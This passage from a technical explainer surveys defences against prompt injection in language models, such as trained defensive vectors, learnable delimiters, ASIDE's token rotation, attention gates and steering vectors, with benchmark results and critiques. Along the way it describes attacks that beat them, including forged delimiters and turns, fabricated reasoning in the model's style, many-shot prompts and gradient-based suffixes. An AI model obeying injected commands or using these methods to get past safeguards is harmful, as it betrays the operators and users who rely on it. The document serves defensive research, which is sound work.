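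They also tested text more directly by optimising a written defence with TextGrad, in which a language model repeatedly criticises and rewrites a prompt. On Qwen2.5 the resulting prompt was useless, with an ASR of 97.6% on AlpacaFarm. On Llama 3 it stopped every stock attack on AlpacaFarm but ruined the model's answers on SEP, where the win rate fell from 50% to 1.1%. The comparison was uneven, because TextGrad had only verbal feedback on at most 1,200 examples (150 steps of eight), while the vectors were trained with exact gradients on 51,000. The experiment shows that good vectors are easier to find than good wording, but good wording may still exist.

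### Position and number

Trained vectors work badly at the end of the input. When Chen and colleagues trained five vectors for that position, just before the response, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 fell to 0%, but the win rate also fell, from 29.1% to 5.1%. A model that answers badly will also fail to carry out the attacker's request, so the 0% is not evidence of a good defence. With five vectors trained for the start of the input, the attack success rate was 0.5% and the win rate was 28.5%.

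With causal attention, later text attends to earlier vectors, so vectors at the start can affect how the model processes every token of the instruction and the data, while vectors at the end can affect only the response. Chen and colleagues instead suggest that vectors at the start do better because they can attend to all the text that follows, which causal attention doesn't allow.

How many vectors a model needs varies a lot. These are the AlpacaFarm ASRs, again in percent:

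| Model | No vectors | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3 7B | 84.6 | 70.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.3 | 38.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

A single vector is enough for either Llama model but does little for Falcon3. Twenty vectors lowered Falcon3's win rate by 2.4 points and needed a learning rate ten times higher to train well. Five was a compromise that worked on all four models. Across five training runs on Llama 3.1, the SEP figure ranged from 1.5% to 4.2%, so differences of a point or two between methods may be due to chance.

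### Marking where the data begins and ends

DefensiveTokens apply to the input as a whole and leave it to the model's existing markers to show where the data starts. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, trained vectors to do the marking. Their Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters are four vectors, one at each end of the instruction and one at each end of the data:

[t<sub>IB</sub>; I; t<sub>IE</sub>; t<sub>DB</sub>; D; t<sub>DE</sub>]

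I is the trusted instruction, D is the data, and the subscripts stand for instruction begin, instruction end, data begin and data end. The words of the instruction are still ordinary text, as they are with DefensiveTokens. The vectors tell the model which stretch of text to obey, and an operator could change the task completely without retraining them. (ASIDE takes the idea further and labels every token of the data, but it needs changes to the model.)

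Because attention is causal, the attacker cannot alter the state of the data-begin vector, which comes before any hostile text. The data-end vector comes after the data, so its state in the deeper layers depends on what the attacker wrote.

Zhao and colleagues used the same dataset as Chen's group, froze the weights and trained the vectors on a loss with two parts:

L = −log p(y⁺) − λ log σ(β[log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)])

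Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the frozen model's answers to the clean input and the attacked input. Both probabilities are computed with the delimiters in place. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The settings were λ = 0.3 and β = 0.1. The first part is the loss that DefensiveTokens use. The second part applies only to attacked examples and falls as the clean answer becomes more probable relative to the hijacked one. If log p(y⁺) is 30 higher than log p(y⁻), then σ(3) is 0.95 and the second part, before weighting by λ, is only 0.05. If it is 30 lower, the second part is 3.05.

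Preference terms in the loss can hurt performance when so few parameters are trained. When Chen and colleagues trained one vector with SecAlign's loss, which also uses preferences, the win rate on Llama 3.1 fell from 29.1% to 18.7%. The delimiters avoid this drop, perhaps because the first part of their loss dominates.

Zhao and colleagues tested the same four models and reported an ASR of 0% on AlpacaFarm for all of them, between 0.11% and 0.19% on TaskTracker, and about 2% or less on SEP. The gain over DefensiveTokens on SEP is clearest for Falcon3, where the ASR fell from 6.7% to 1.6%. Results on CyberSecEval2 are mixed, but that benchmark has only 55 cases. On Llama 3, the ASR was 7.3% with the delimiters and 3.6% with DefensiveTokens, a difference of two cases.

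Zhao and colleagues report that the delimiters have the highest AlpacaFarm win rate, a measure of usefulness, of any defence on every model, but their table mixes two scales. Its figures for StruQ, SecAlign and the written defences match those Chen and colleagues had published, while its figures for the undefended model, DefensiveTokens and the delimiters are on a different scale. Undefended Llama 3 scores 33.8% in Zhao and colleagues' table and 26.5% in Chen and colleagues'. This makes the delimiters' 35.7% look far better than the 28.0% for StruQ's adapter. Compared with the undefended model on the same scale, the delimiters gain 1.9 points and the adapter gains 1.5.

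### Does the placement explain the result?

To show that the position of the vectors matters, Zhao and colleagues moved all four to the start of the input and trained them there with the first part of the loss. This setup is nearly the same as DefensiveTokens, which uses five vectors, so the two groups' figures for Llama 3.1 (ASR in percent) should be close.

| Vectors | AlpacaFarm | SEP |
|---|---|---|
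| Four at the start (Zhao and colleagues) | 23.08 | 33.81 |
| Four at the boundaries, first part of the loss | 0.48 | 3.43 |
| Four at the boundaries, both parts | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Five at the start (Chen and colleagues) | 0.48 | 2.8 |

The two results are far apart. Having one fewer vector can't explain the gap, because Chen's group reached 0.48% on AlpacaFarm with a single vector. Chance can't explain it either, since the worst of their five runs on SEP was 4.2%. The two groups used different mixes of training attacks, which may be part of the reason. The ablation therefore compares the boundary placement with a prefix that works much less well than the published one. Against the published prefix, boundary vectors trained on the same kind of loss show no advantage on this model. The lower SEP figure in the third row appears only with the second part of the loss, and it is within the range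 of Chen's repeated runs.

The complete method beats the published DefensiveTokens results on Falcon3 and Qwen2.5. Boundary placement may well help on these models, but the ablation covers only the two Llama models.

### Forged delimiters

Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the delimiters and type imitations of them around the injected command, for example to suggest that the data has ended and a new instruction has begun. Across five such patterns, the highest ASR on any model was 0.48%, or one success in 208, but the training data had included the same five patterns. The test shows that the vectors can be trained to resist imitations included in the training data, but not whether they would resist new ones. Zhao and colleagues do not report testing any gradient-based attack, even though one succeeded nearly half the time against DefensiveTokens, their closest rival,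 and there is no reason yet to think that the delimiters would do better.

Zhao and colleagues say the delimiters resist forgery because their meaning comes from trained embeddings, which typed imitations don't acquire. That holds only if the software splits a typed imitation into ordinary tokens. The delimiters are added to the model's vocabulary, and tokenisers can be set up to convert the written name of a special token into the token itself. An attacker who typed the name would then get the real vector, and the operator would lose exclusive write access without anyone changing the model's files.

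*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) examines this weakness in the existing markers of open-weight models. On some models, a system-message instruction to treat the user's message as data stopped a plain injected command but failed against a forged turn. Removing the marker's reserved identifier stopped the forged turn. Delimiters need the same precaution. It probably matters less for DefensiveTokens, since an attacker would gain little by inserting another copy of a vector that leads the model to ignore injected commands.

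### Independent tests

No independent test of the delimiters, which date from October 2026, seems to have appeared by early December. Three later studies have used DefensiveTokens.

Penman, who proposes a competing defence, tested them on Llama 3.1 8B and found that the results depended heavily on the benchmark. PIArena plants realistic attacks, such as phishing links, in passages that the model reads to answer questions. The ASR fell from 59% to 3% on one group of passages and from 95% to 17.5% on another. TensorTrust consists of attacks that people wrote to defeat a system prompt guarding an access code. On this benchmark the ASR fell only from 68.9% to 36.5%, though Meta-SecAlign, a model trained against injection, did worse at 43.2%. Chen's group had measured an ASR of 0.19% for the same Llama model on TaskTracker. All three benchmarks use fixed attacks that aren't adapted to the defence.

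Penman also found that DefensiveTokens made Llama 3.1 less likely to answer questions it should answer, a problem the win rates had not shown. In SEP, the data contains a hidden, harmless extra question that the model should ignore. A second version puts the extra question in the trusted instruction, where the model should answer it. Llama 3.1 answered 91.3% of these trusted questions without a defence and 55.3% with DefensiveTokens. The sample was small, at 300 items, but the drop is much too large to be noise.

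The training data probably explains this. Every attacked example has one legitimate instruction, and any other request comes from the attacker. A model can do well on such examples by ignoring extra requests wherever they appear. If the kettle shop's system prompt asked for a summary and then a list of common faults, the vectors might cause the model to skip the list.

The defence transfers across languages. For *A Cross-Lingual Security Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Small Language Models* (2026), Fuziwara Filho, de Aguiar and Traina trained five vectors on medical questions in Portuguese and tested them with injected commands in five languages. On Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate for English commands fell from 99.2% to 1.7%, and the rate was no higher than 3.6% in any language. The vectors therefore can't depend only on particular Portuguese phrases. On Phi-4 Mini, a smaller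 model, between 15% and 26% of the attacks still succeeded. Fuziwara Filho and colleagues used the same seven types of attack in training and testing, and they did not measure whether the medical answers remained useful.

The least encouraging result comes from a task where the data is people's opinions. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, had Llama 3.1 8B write a consensus statement from several participants' views on a policy question, then replaced one view with an attack. Without a defence, the attack changed the statement's position in 57.9% of cases. Gudiño-Rosero then trained the model to prefer the untampered statements and added either 20 DefensiveTokens or a newer version of SecAlign. Both combinations still failed in 46% to 47% of cases. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the vectors. Some of the attacks also relied on invented polls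 or false expert endorsements, which a model can treat as true even if it follows no commands in its data.

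## Labelling every token with its source inside the model

Trained delimiters mark only the edges of the data. A word in the middle of a long review still has the same embedding as it would in the shop's instruction. Another approach leaves the instruction and the data as text but changes each token's embedding according to its source. The kettle shop's software gets the system prompt from the shop and the reviews from strangers, so it can label each token with its source and pass the labels to the model alongside the text.

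### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) labels each token as instruction or data. An instruction token keeps its usual embedding. A data token starts with the same embedding, but the software rotates it by 90 degrees before the first layer.

To do this, it splits the embedding into pairs of numbers and turns each pair (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) into (−x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>). Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the embedding of "report" was (3, 1). The model would receive (3, 1) when the word appeared in the shop's instruction and (−1, 3) when it appeared in the competitor's review. Both vectors have length √10, and their dot product is 3·(−1) + 1·3 = 0, so they are at right angles. A real embedding of 4,096 numbers has 2,048 such pairs.

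The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters. It also preserves the angles between embeddings, so "kettle" and "lid" are as similar to each other in the data as in the instruction. This makes it easier to reuse what the model learned in pretraining.

The model still has to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues trained all the weights of base models on about 52,000 ordinary examples, each with an instruction, an input and a good answer. In every example, they rotated only the input. None of the examples contained an attack, so any gain in security comes from the change in the embeddings, not from practice at spotting injections. When they tried other angles on Qwen3 8B, separation was best at 90 degrees and got worse on either side, even though a rotation of 180 degrees moves each embedding further.

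### A learned vector for each source

An earlier method adds a vector to each token's embedding instead of rotating it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, train one vector for each source a token can come from: the system prompt, the user, outside data or the model's own output. If the data vector were (0.5, −2), the embedding of "report" in a review would change from (3, 1) to (3.5, −1). Every data token's embedding shifts by the same vector, whereas a rotation moves each embedding in a direction that depends on the embedding itself.

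The idea comes from BERT, an older language model that used such vectors to tell two passages apart. In a model whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers each, the four vectors add only 16,384 parameters, but Wu and colleagues also retrained the rest of the model.

### Who sets the label

With both methods, the application sets the label, and nothing in the text can change it. The competitor can type a fake delimiter or write that the next sentence comes from the shop, but the software will label those words as data too. To pass off a word as an instruction in ASIDE, the competitor would need another token whose rotated embedding equals that word's normal one, and a fixed vocabulary is very unlikely to contain one.

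This means that only the operator can set the labels, as long as the application assigns them correctly. If a customer pastes a review into the chat box, for example, the software may mislabel it as the customer's own request. The model's output also needs a label. If the output is labelled as trusted, any command the model quotes from a review becomes trusted too. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ASIDE originally treated the model's response as data, which avoids this problem.

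Like the other channels, labels don't provide non-interference, so only experiments can show how much they help.

### Separation scores

Zverev and colleagues' main measure is the separation score from SEP, the benchmark that puts an extra question, or probe, in either the instruction or the data. The score is the share of probes that the model ignores in the data, out of those it answers in the instruction. If a model answers 60 of 100 probes in the instruction, and 15 of those 60 in the data, its score is 45/60, or 75%.

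The ordinary models in this comparison had the same training without labels. They also had special tokens around the data and a written explanation of which part was which. These are the separation scores in percent for four of the six models:

| Model | Ordinary | Added vector | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
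| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

On these four models, rotation did not reduce the share of probes answered when they appeared in the instruction. Mistral 7B had the largest gain, 44.1 points, but this result is less convincing because its share fell from 45.0% to 25.3%. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to a brittle measure of usefulness, since Mistral did slightly better than before on a separate test of answer quality.

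With a score of 71.4%, Qwen3 still obeyed more than a quarter of the relevant probes when they were in the data. Comparing published results, Penman calculates that ASIDE closes 48% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, against 96% for Penman's own overlays. Unlike ASIDE, the overlays leave the model's weights frozen, and an operator can switch them off for a single request.

### Injection results

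On BIPIA, a benchmark of commands hidden in text such as emails and web pages, rotation cut the average attack success rate across the six models from 14.7% to 4.9%. When the commands were hidden in computer code, the rate fell from 15.3% to 8.8%. The drop was proportionally smaller on the StruQ attacks, which try to make the model print a given word. With the injection at the end of the data, the average rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%.

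Most of the StruQ improvement came from a few models. The rate fell from 47.0% to 8.1% on Qwen3 8B, though the ordinary version of that model varied greatly between runs. On Llama 3.1 8B it fell only from 43.3% to 41.3%. When the attacker typed the injection both before and after the data, Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with rotation than without.

Zverev and colleagues also tested attacks typed by users, with the operator's rule as the instruction and the user's message as data. The average fell by about nine points on two benchmarks where attackers try to get past a secret password or access code. It fell by 2.7 points on a third benchmark and not at all on a fourth. All these attacks were fixed in advance, and the researchers ran no adaptive or gradient-based ones.

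The evidence on added vectors is contradictory. Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on clean data and tested it against 17 kinds of injection. On average, the attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the plain model. Adding source vectors or special delimiters alone made no difference, but adding both lowered the rate to 49%. Zverev and colleagues also combined the two and found almost no average benefit on BIPIA or StruQ.

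One attack on Llama 2 13B fakes the end of the model's answer and then adds a new instruction. It succeeded 60% of the time against Wu and colleagues' model, which uses added vectors, and 99% of the time against Zverev and colleagues' version of that model. It succeeded about 62% of the time against ASIDE, the rotated model, which is no better than Wu and colleagues' original result. The two groups' different training data may explain the gap between their results for added vectors, but ASIDE's advantage still depends partly on whose version of the older method is right.

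Wu and colleagues tested an attack in which GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote the injected text, using the model's responses to make it more effective. The vectors lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to 43% on a model trained without attack examples, and from 35% to 30% on one trained with them. Their models failed almost completely against adaptive jailbreaks, which a source label can do little to prevent.

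### Labels in an agent, and labels inside attention

Each of ASIDE's original tests had one instruction and one answer. Shilov and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote ASIDE, trained an ASIDE version of GPT-OSS-20B, a newer reasoning model that can call tools. They tried several kinds of training data and several ways of fine-tuning. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, the best version completed 9.5% of the tasks with no attack present, compared with 66.3% for the undefended model. No attack succeeded against it, but this is weak evidence of security because the model could barely use its tools.

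The result may be due more to the training than to the rotation. Full fine-tuning on single-turn examples can damage skills the examples never use, and Shilov and colleagues suspect this is why ASIDE also lost accuracy on exam questions with worked examples. Nobody seems to have tested rotation with training data that includes tool use.

Shilov and colleagues' own method keeps the labels but applies them inside attention and freezes the model's weights. Each attention head has a set of learned gates between 0 and 1. The software multiplies each of the head's attention weights by the gate for that token's label, then scales the results to add up to 1. Without gates, the shop's instruction and an injected command with equal weights would each get half of the attention. With a gate of 0.9 for trusted text and 0.1 for untrusted text, the instruction gets 90% and the command 10%. A soft prompt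 can't change this ratio within a layer. Some heads can keep high gates for the reviews, so the model can still summarise them.

The gates for GPT-OSS-20B consist of 18,432 numbers. Their training data, unlike ASIDE's, included injected commands for the model to ignore. Shilov and colleagues tested the gates with adaptive attacks, including one in which a second language model learned by trial and error to write injections. Its best version succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 85% against a SecAlign adapter and 10% against the gates.

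An attacker with access to the weights did better, still reaching a 50% success rate, though the gates roughly tripled the computation needed. The gates also reduced task completion in some settings. The gated model completed 63.2% of AgentDojo tasks, close to the undefended figure, but only 41.7% on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, compared with 58.3% for the undefended model. It also warned users about injected commands less often, in 3% of cases instead of 11%, apparently because it largely ignored them.

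*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) describes a related design that adjusts attention according to each token's origin. On Llama 3 8B, the design reduced GCG's success rate from 50.7% to 1.4%. However, the attack used a search for a single suffix that would work across many inputs, which is harder than tailoring a suffix to each input.

### Whether the model goes by the label

A label that attackers cannot forge is of little use if the model relies on other evidence to decide whose text to obey. Ye and colleagues, who found in their gardening experiment that style outweighed the role markers, call this problem role confusion. They argue that a model gives text the authority of the user, or of its own reasoning, when the text sounds like that source or contains a claim to come from it.

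The same thing happened when they marked the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. On four models, their classifier still gave the messages an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text.

They also tested the effect on behaviour by adding fabricated reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model. The attack succeeded 61% of the time, but only 10% of the time when they reworded the same reasoning in a plainer style. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones, at 60% against 63%, which suggests that the models' compliance did not depend on the merits of the argument.

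The models in these experiments had only the usual role markers. The most direct evidence for a model with a label on every token comes from Zverev and colleagues, who took a trained ASIDE model and replaced the rotated embeddings of the probes in the data with unrotated ones, leaving the words unchanged. The model then answered the probes almost twice as often. The label therefore affects what the model obeys but doesn't fully determine it, since the model still answered some probes that were labelled correctly.

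ASIDE's training may be one reason, because the text labelled as an instruction in its examples also reads like an instruction, so label and style rarely conflict. Charles Ye, commenting online as charlescye, expects that getting models to use such embeddings will be the hard part. Ye suspects that models form habits about roles in pretraining, before any labels exist, and that these habits are difficult to override with later training.

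Labels can change how a model represents roles. When Shilov and colleagues applied Ye's classifiers to their gated model, the classifiers identified tool output as tool output much more often, and injected commands looked less like user text to them. The model also resisted attacks better, as we would expect if role confusion helps attacks succeed. This is only a correlation, and it is weaker evidence if the classifiers measure something that accompanies obedience without causing it.

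### The disputed steering test

Owain Mogford, a professional red-teamer, repeated Ye and colleagues' main experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card, and the results pointed in the same direction. But Mogford noted that style might change the classifier's reading and the model's obedience separately. In that case, the reading could help predict whether the model will obey, but changing the reading would not change the model's obedience.

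Mogford attached forged reasoning to 16 harmful questions and, without changing the text, steered the model's activations along the classifier's "reasoning" direction. The classifier's reading moved as expected, but the attack success rate hardly changed. With the reading set to about 0.93 in both cases, attacks in the model's own style succeeded 75% of the time, while reworded attacks succeeded 25% of the time. This seemed to show that the role signal didn't cause obedience.

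Mogford then tested whether steering worked at all in this set-up, using a vector built from the difference between successful and refused attacks. If steering worked, pushing refused attacks towards compliance should have raised their success rate, but the rate fell from 25% to 19%. Since even this vector had no useful effect, the earlier result was not evidence about the role signal, and Mogford withdrew the claim.

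A stronger intervention, replacing the activations for the forged passage with those from its reworded version, cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size cut it just as much. Mogford therefore calls the question unresolved. He leans towards the thermometer view because about 95% of the difference between the two styles lies outside the directions that the classifier uses, and because the classifier no longer predicts which attacks succeed when all of them are written in the same style.

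Ye replied that the classifier's directions only measure the model's sense of role, and that the causal claim never relied on steering along them. Ye's group had also tried steering, but its early successes did not hold up. The group bases its argument on the experiment with agents, where they kept the injected command fixed and changed only the text around it, such as a statement that the command came from the user. Any other factor that could explain both the classifier's reading and the model's obedience would have to vary with the true role markers, respond to false claims about the source, and influence compliance. Ye argues that such a factor would be the perceived role, or part of it. Ye concedes that the experiments with forged reasoning are harder to interpret, because rewording changes many things at once.

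The argument assumes that a false claim about the source affects obedience only by changing the perceived role. The claim could also work as ordinary persuasion, by giving the model a reason to think the command is authorised.

A later steering experiment on the same model supports Ye's view. The steering vector was the model's activations for a command after a claim that it came from the user, minus its activations for the same command after a claim that it came from a tool. Adding this vector raised the success rate of an injected command from near zero to almost 80%, and subtracting it from commands presented as the user's lowered their success rate to almost zero. The vector may carry more than role, since it contains whatever distinguishes the two claims, and the experiment did not cover forged reasoning. But it does show that an internal signal linked to the apparent source can control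 whether the model obeys the same words, and a source label needs to influence that kind of signal.

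## Steering vectors that enforce a rule

In the last experiment, a steering vector changed whose commands the model obeyed without any change to the text. An operator could also use such a vector in deployment to make a model follow a rule. For example, the kettle shop might want its summaries never to include a telephone number, because someone could plant a fraudster's number in a review.

### Extracting a vector from examples

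Turner and colleagues got a vector from a single pair of prompts. The method most researchers now use, contrastive activation addition, averages over many examples. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, define the vector as

v = (mean of a(x) over texts with the behaviour) − (mean of a(x) over texts without it)

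where a(x) is the activation at one layer, at the last token of text x. Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two texts with telephone numbers give (5, 1) and (3, 7), and two without give (1, 2) and (−1, 6). The means are (4, 4) and (0, 4), so v is (4, 0). The second number varies with the topic of the text, and averaging cancels it out.

The operator then has to choose a layer, a set of positions and a steering factor. Akar notes in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) that researchers commonly use the middle and later layers, and that contrastive activation addition applies the vector at every token the model generates. A factor that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the output incoherent. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), a vector's effect can also vary substantially with the concept,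 prompt template, dataset and layer, and it can weaken when the inputs differ from those used to build the vector.

To suppress a behaviour, the operator can subtract a fixed multiple of v from the activation or remove the activation's component along v. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives two tests for whether a direction reliably controls a behaviour: adding it should produce the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour.

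### Training one vector to add and to suppress

An operator can also train a vector by gradient descent. The usual loss makes answers that show the behaviour more probable when the software adds the vector, and it doesn't train for suppression. Wu and colleagues, in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained for both at once with a method they call RePS, short for reference-free preference steering. (They are a different group from the one that trained a vector for each source of text.)

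Each training example has an instruction and two answers, an ordinary answer y and an answer y<sup>c</sup> that includes the concept, such as a telephone number. The loss is

L = −log σ(Δ<sup>+</sup>) − log σ(Δ<sup>−</sup>)

Δ<sup>+</sup> = β<sup>+</sup> ℓ<sub>add</sub>(y<sup>c</sup>) − ℓ<sub>add</sub>(y)

Δ<sup>−</sup> = β<sup>−</sup> ℓ<sub>remove</sub>(y) − ℓ<sub>remove</sub>(y<sup>c</sup>)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token of an answer. For ℓ<sub>add</sub>, the software adds v multiplied by a randomly chosen positive factor. For ℓ<sub>remove</sub>, it removes the positive component along v. The weights β<sup>+</sup> and β<sup>−</sup> are at least 1, and each grows when the unmodified model assigns the preferred answer a much lower probability than the other one.

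In this example, both weights are 1. With v added, the answer with the telephone number averages −1 and the ordinary answer averages −3, so Δ<sup>+</sup> is 2 and the first term of the loss is only 0.13. If the averages are the same after removal, Δ<sup>−</sup> is −2 and the second term is 2.13. The vector adds telephone numbers well, but removing it doesn't get rid of them, so training keeps adjusting v.

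Wu and colleagues measured the results on AxBench, a steering benchmark. A language model marks each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the user's instruction and how fluent it is. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. A zero on any mark makes the final score 0, so an answer that includes the concept but is gibberish scores 0.

On Gemma-2-9B, one of Google's open-weight models, RePS vectors at layer 20 scored 0.892 for adding a concept. Vectors trained with the usual loss scored 0.788, difference-of-means vectors 0.322 and a written system prompt 1.075. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, RePS vectors scored 1.269 and vectors trained with the usual loss scored 1.228. That 0.041 gap is too small to mean much, since repeated runs of the same configuration differed by up to 0.05.

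### Comparing vectors with system prompts

To test suppression, Wu and colleagues reversed the concept score, so an answer scores well if it avoids the concept and still answers the user fluently. They trained the vectors partly by removing a component, but in the tests they subtracted a fixed amount by using a negative steering factor. They compared the vectors with a system prompt, written by another language model, that told the model to avoid the concept.

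The first two rows below cover 100 concepts. For these, Wu and colleagues rewrote the users' requests to draw out the concept, but the requests did not attack the system prompt. The last two rows cover 20 concepts, all simple rules, and the users told the model to disregard its instructions.

| Test | Model | System prompt before user's text | System prompt after user's text | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
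| Concepts, no attack | Gemma-3-12B | 1.297 | not reported | 1.035 |
| Concepts, no attack | Gemma-3-27B | 1.258 | not reported | 1.031 |
| Rules, under attack | Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Rules, under attack | Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Without an attack, prompting is clearly better. Under attack, the vector scores about twice as high as the better of the two prompts on the 12B model and more than two and a half times as high on the 27B model. With the vector, there is no written rule for the attacker to argue against. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

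Subtracting the first two rows from the last two doesn't show how much an attack lowers the score, because the concepts differ and a program, instead of a language model, checked whether the answers kept to the 20 rules. The vector was the better of the two defences on the 27B model, but both were weak, and 0.734 out of 2 is still a poor score.

The vector's advantage over the system prompt also depends on the layer. On Gemma-2-9B, a vector at layer 20 scored 0.952 under attack, while the system prompt scored 0.561. At layer 31 the vector scored 0.518, slightly worse than the prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that steering is more robust on every model, but this holds only for a well-chosen layer.

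They also tried a many-shot attack on Gemma-3-12B, in which the user fills the prompt with questions and answers that break the rule. They applied the vector only to the last 100 tokens of the prompt and to the response, because these prompts are long. As the number of examples grew, the vector did much better than a system prompt placed first and about as well as one placed after the user's text. However, the model is prone to leak a system prompt placed last.

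### Whether the attacks tested the vector

These attacks targeted system prompts. Telling a model to disregard its written instructions is a natural way to defeat a written rule, but there is no reason to expect it to work well against a vector. The attackers did not search for text that would work on the steered model. The experiment therefore shows that a vector avoids a weakness of system prompts, but it does not test how well the vector would resist an attacker who knew about it.

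The rules were also easy for a vector to enforce, since each concerned a plain feature of the output that a program could check. The attacker was the user, so the results don't directly cover commands hidden in a review.

Bigelow and colleagues offer a way to estimate how much hostile text a vector can withstand. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers in an undesirable persona, such as a psychopathic one, and steered it with difference-of-means vectors of different strengths. The log-odds that the model would answer in that persona closely fitted

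aα + b + γN<sup>k</sup>

where α is the steering factor, N is the number of examples, b reflects the model's initial tendency, and a, γ and k are fitted constants, with k below 1. Steering shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount, while each further example adds to them. The persona becomes more likely than not when the sum passes zero.

Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. Without steering, the deficit is 4, so the attacker needs 16 examples (√16 = 4). A steering factor of −4 doubles the deficit to 8, so the attacker needs 64 examples but can still succeed. In the experiments, the predicted crossover points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. With long contexts, the persona was close to its maximum at every steering strength tested.

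This seems to conflict with the many-shot result of Wu and colleagues, whose vector held up well. But they used a different model and a trained vector, and for any given prompt, the formula allows a vector strong enough to withstand it. Bigelow and colleagues also found that the linear relationship breaks down when steering is too strong, and they tested only concepts with two alternatives. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that a vector will withstand longer attacks than those already tried.

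Text may also be able to affect a model in much the same way as a steering vector. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) reports that a search for prompts that exactly reproduce steered activations found none. But an attacker needs only a similar effect on behaviour. Akar found text that almost perfectly reproduced the effect of a vector for answering in German, and text that only partly reproduced the effect of a vector against refusals.

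### Models that recover from steering

Some models partly undo steering without any attack. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate a probability while steering it towards human body positions. It began by discussing standing and sitting, wrote that it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation.

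Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered responses, while the four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. The rate under steering rose to 14.8% when McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, and an attacker could also type such a sentence.

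The model's restarts seem to be prompted by the odd text it has already written rather than by direct detection of the vector. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time. A summary that merely lacks a telephone number contains nothing odd, so a vector enforcing a rule against telephone numbers would probably cause fewer restarts. After a restart, however, the steered model stayed on topic better than the recent text alone could explain. McKenzie and colleagues warn that the same resistance could interfere with steering meant to make a model safer.

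### Steering against injected commands

To resist injection, a vector has to act on how the model treats commands in the data. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* (ICLR 2026) describes classifiers that can detect from a model's activations whether it is carrying out the original task or an injected one. The signal was consistent across models and types of injection. A single steering vector derived from it made models follow the original instruction more often, without retraining them or reducing their general ability to follow instructions.

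The fullest test so far comes from Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*. Russinovich built pairs of episodes in which the model either followed or resisted an embedded command, and took the difference between the mean activations. Each candidate direction then had to pass a causal test on new episodes. Subtracting it had to make the model follow fewer injected commands, and adding it had to make the model follow more. (On one model the second half was impossible to test, because every attack already succeeded.)

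Many directions failed. One cleanly separated successful from unsuccessful attacks, yet steering with it left the attack success rate at about 30%. The direction that distinguishes user text from tool output affected obedience on gpt-oss-20b but not on Qwen3-30B. Russinovich concludes that a signal can predict whether an attack will succeed without controlling the outcome, and that the search for a working direction must be repeated for each model.

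In use, the software subtracts the chosen vector from the activation of every token in a tool's output, at three layers, while the model reads the input. It then rescales the result to its original length:

h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − sd) / ‖h − sd‖

where d is the direction and s the strength. If h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and s is 3, the subtraction gives (0, 4) and the rescaling gives (0, 5). The edit applies to benign and hostile text alike, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. The software has to know which tokens came from a tool, as it does with ASIDE's labels, and text that a customer pastes into the chat gets no protection.

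These are the results on AgentDojo, in percent. The last column gives the tasks completed with no attack present, relative to the unsteered model.

| Model | ASR, unsteered | ASR, steered | Tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5 | 7.9 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.9 | 7.2 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.9 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2 | 5.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |

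The 100% result for Llama-3.1-8B is weak evidence, since this model completed only about a quarter of the tasks to begin with. On gpt-oss-20b, the attacks that still succeeded were all in tasks where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in a document. The vector is meant to stop the model from treating data as commands, but in these cases the model was arguably doing what the user had asked.

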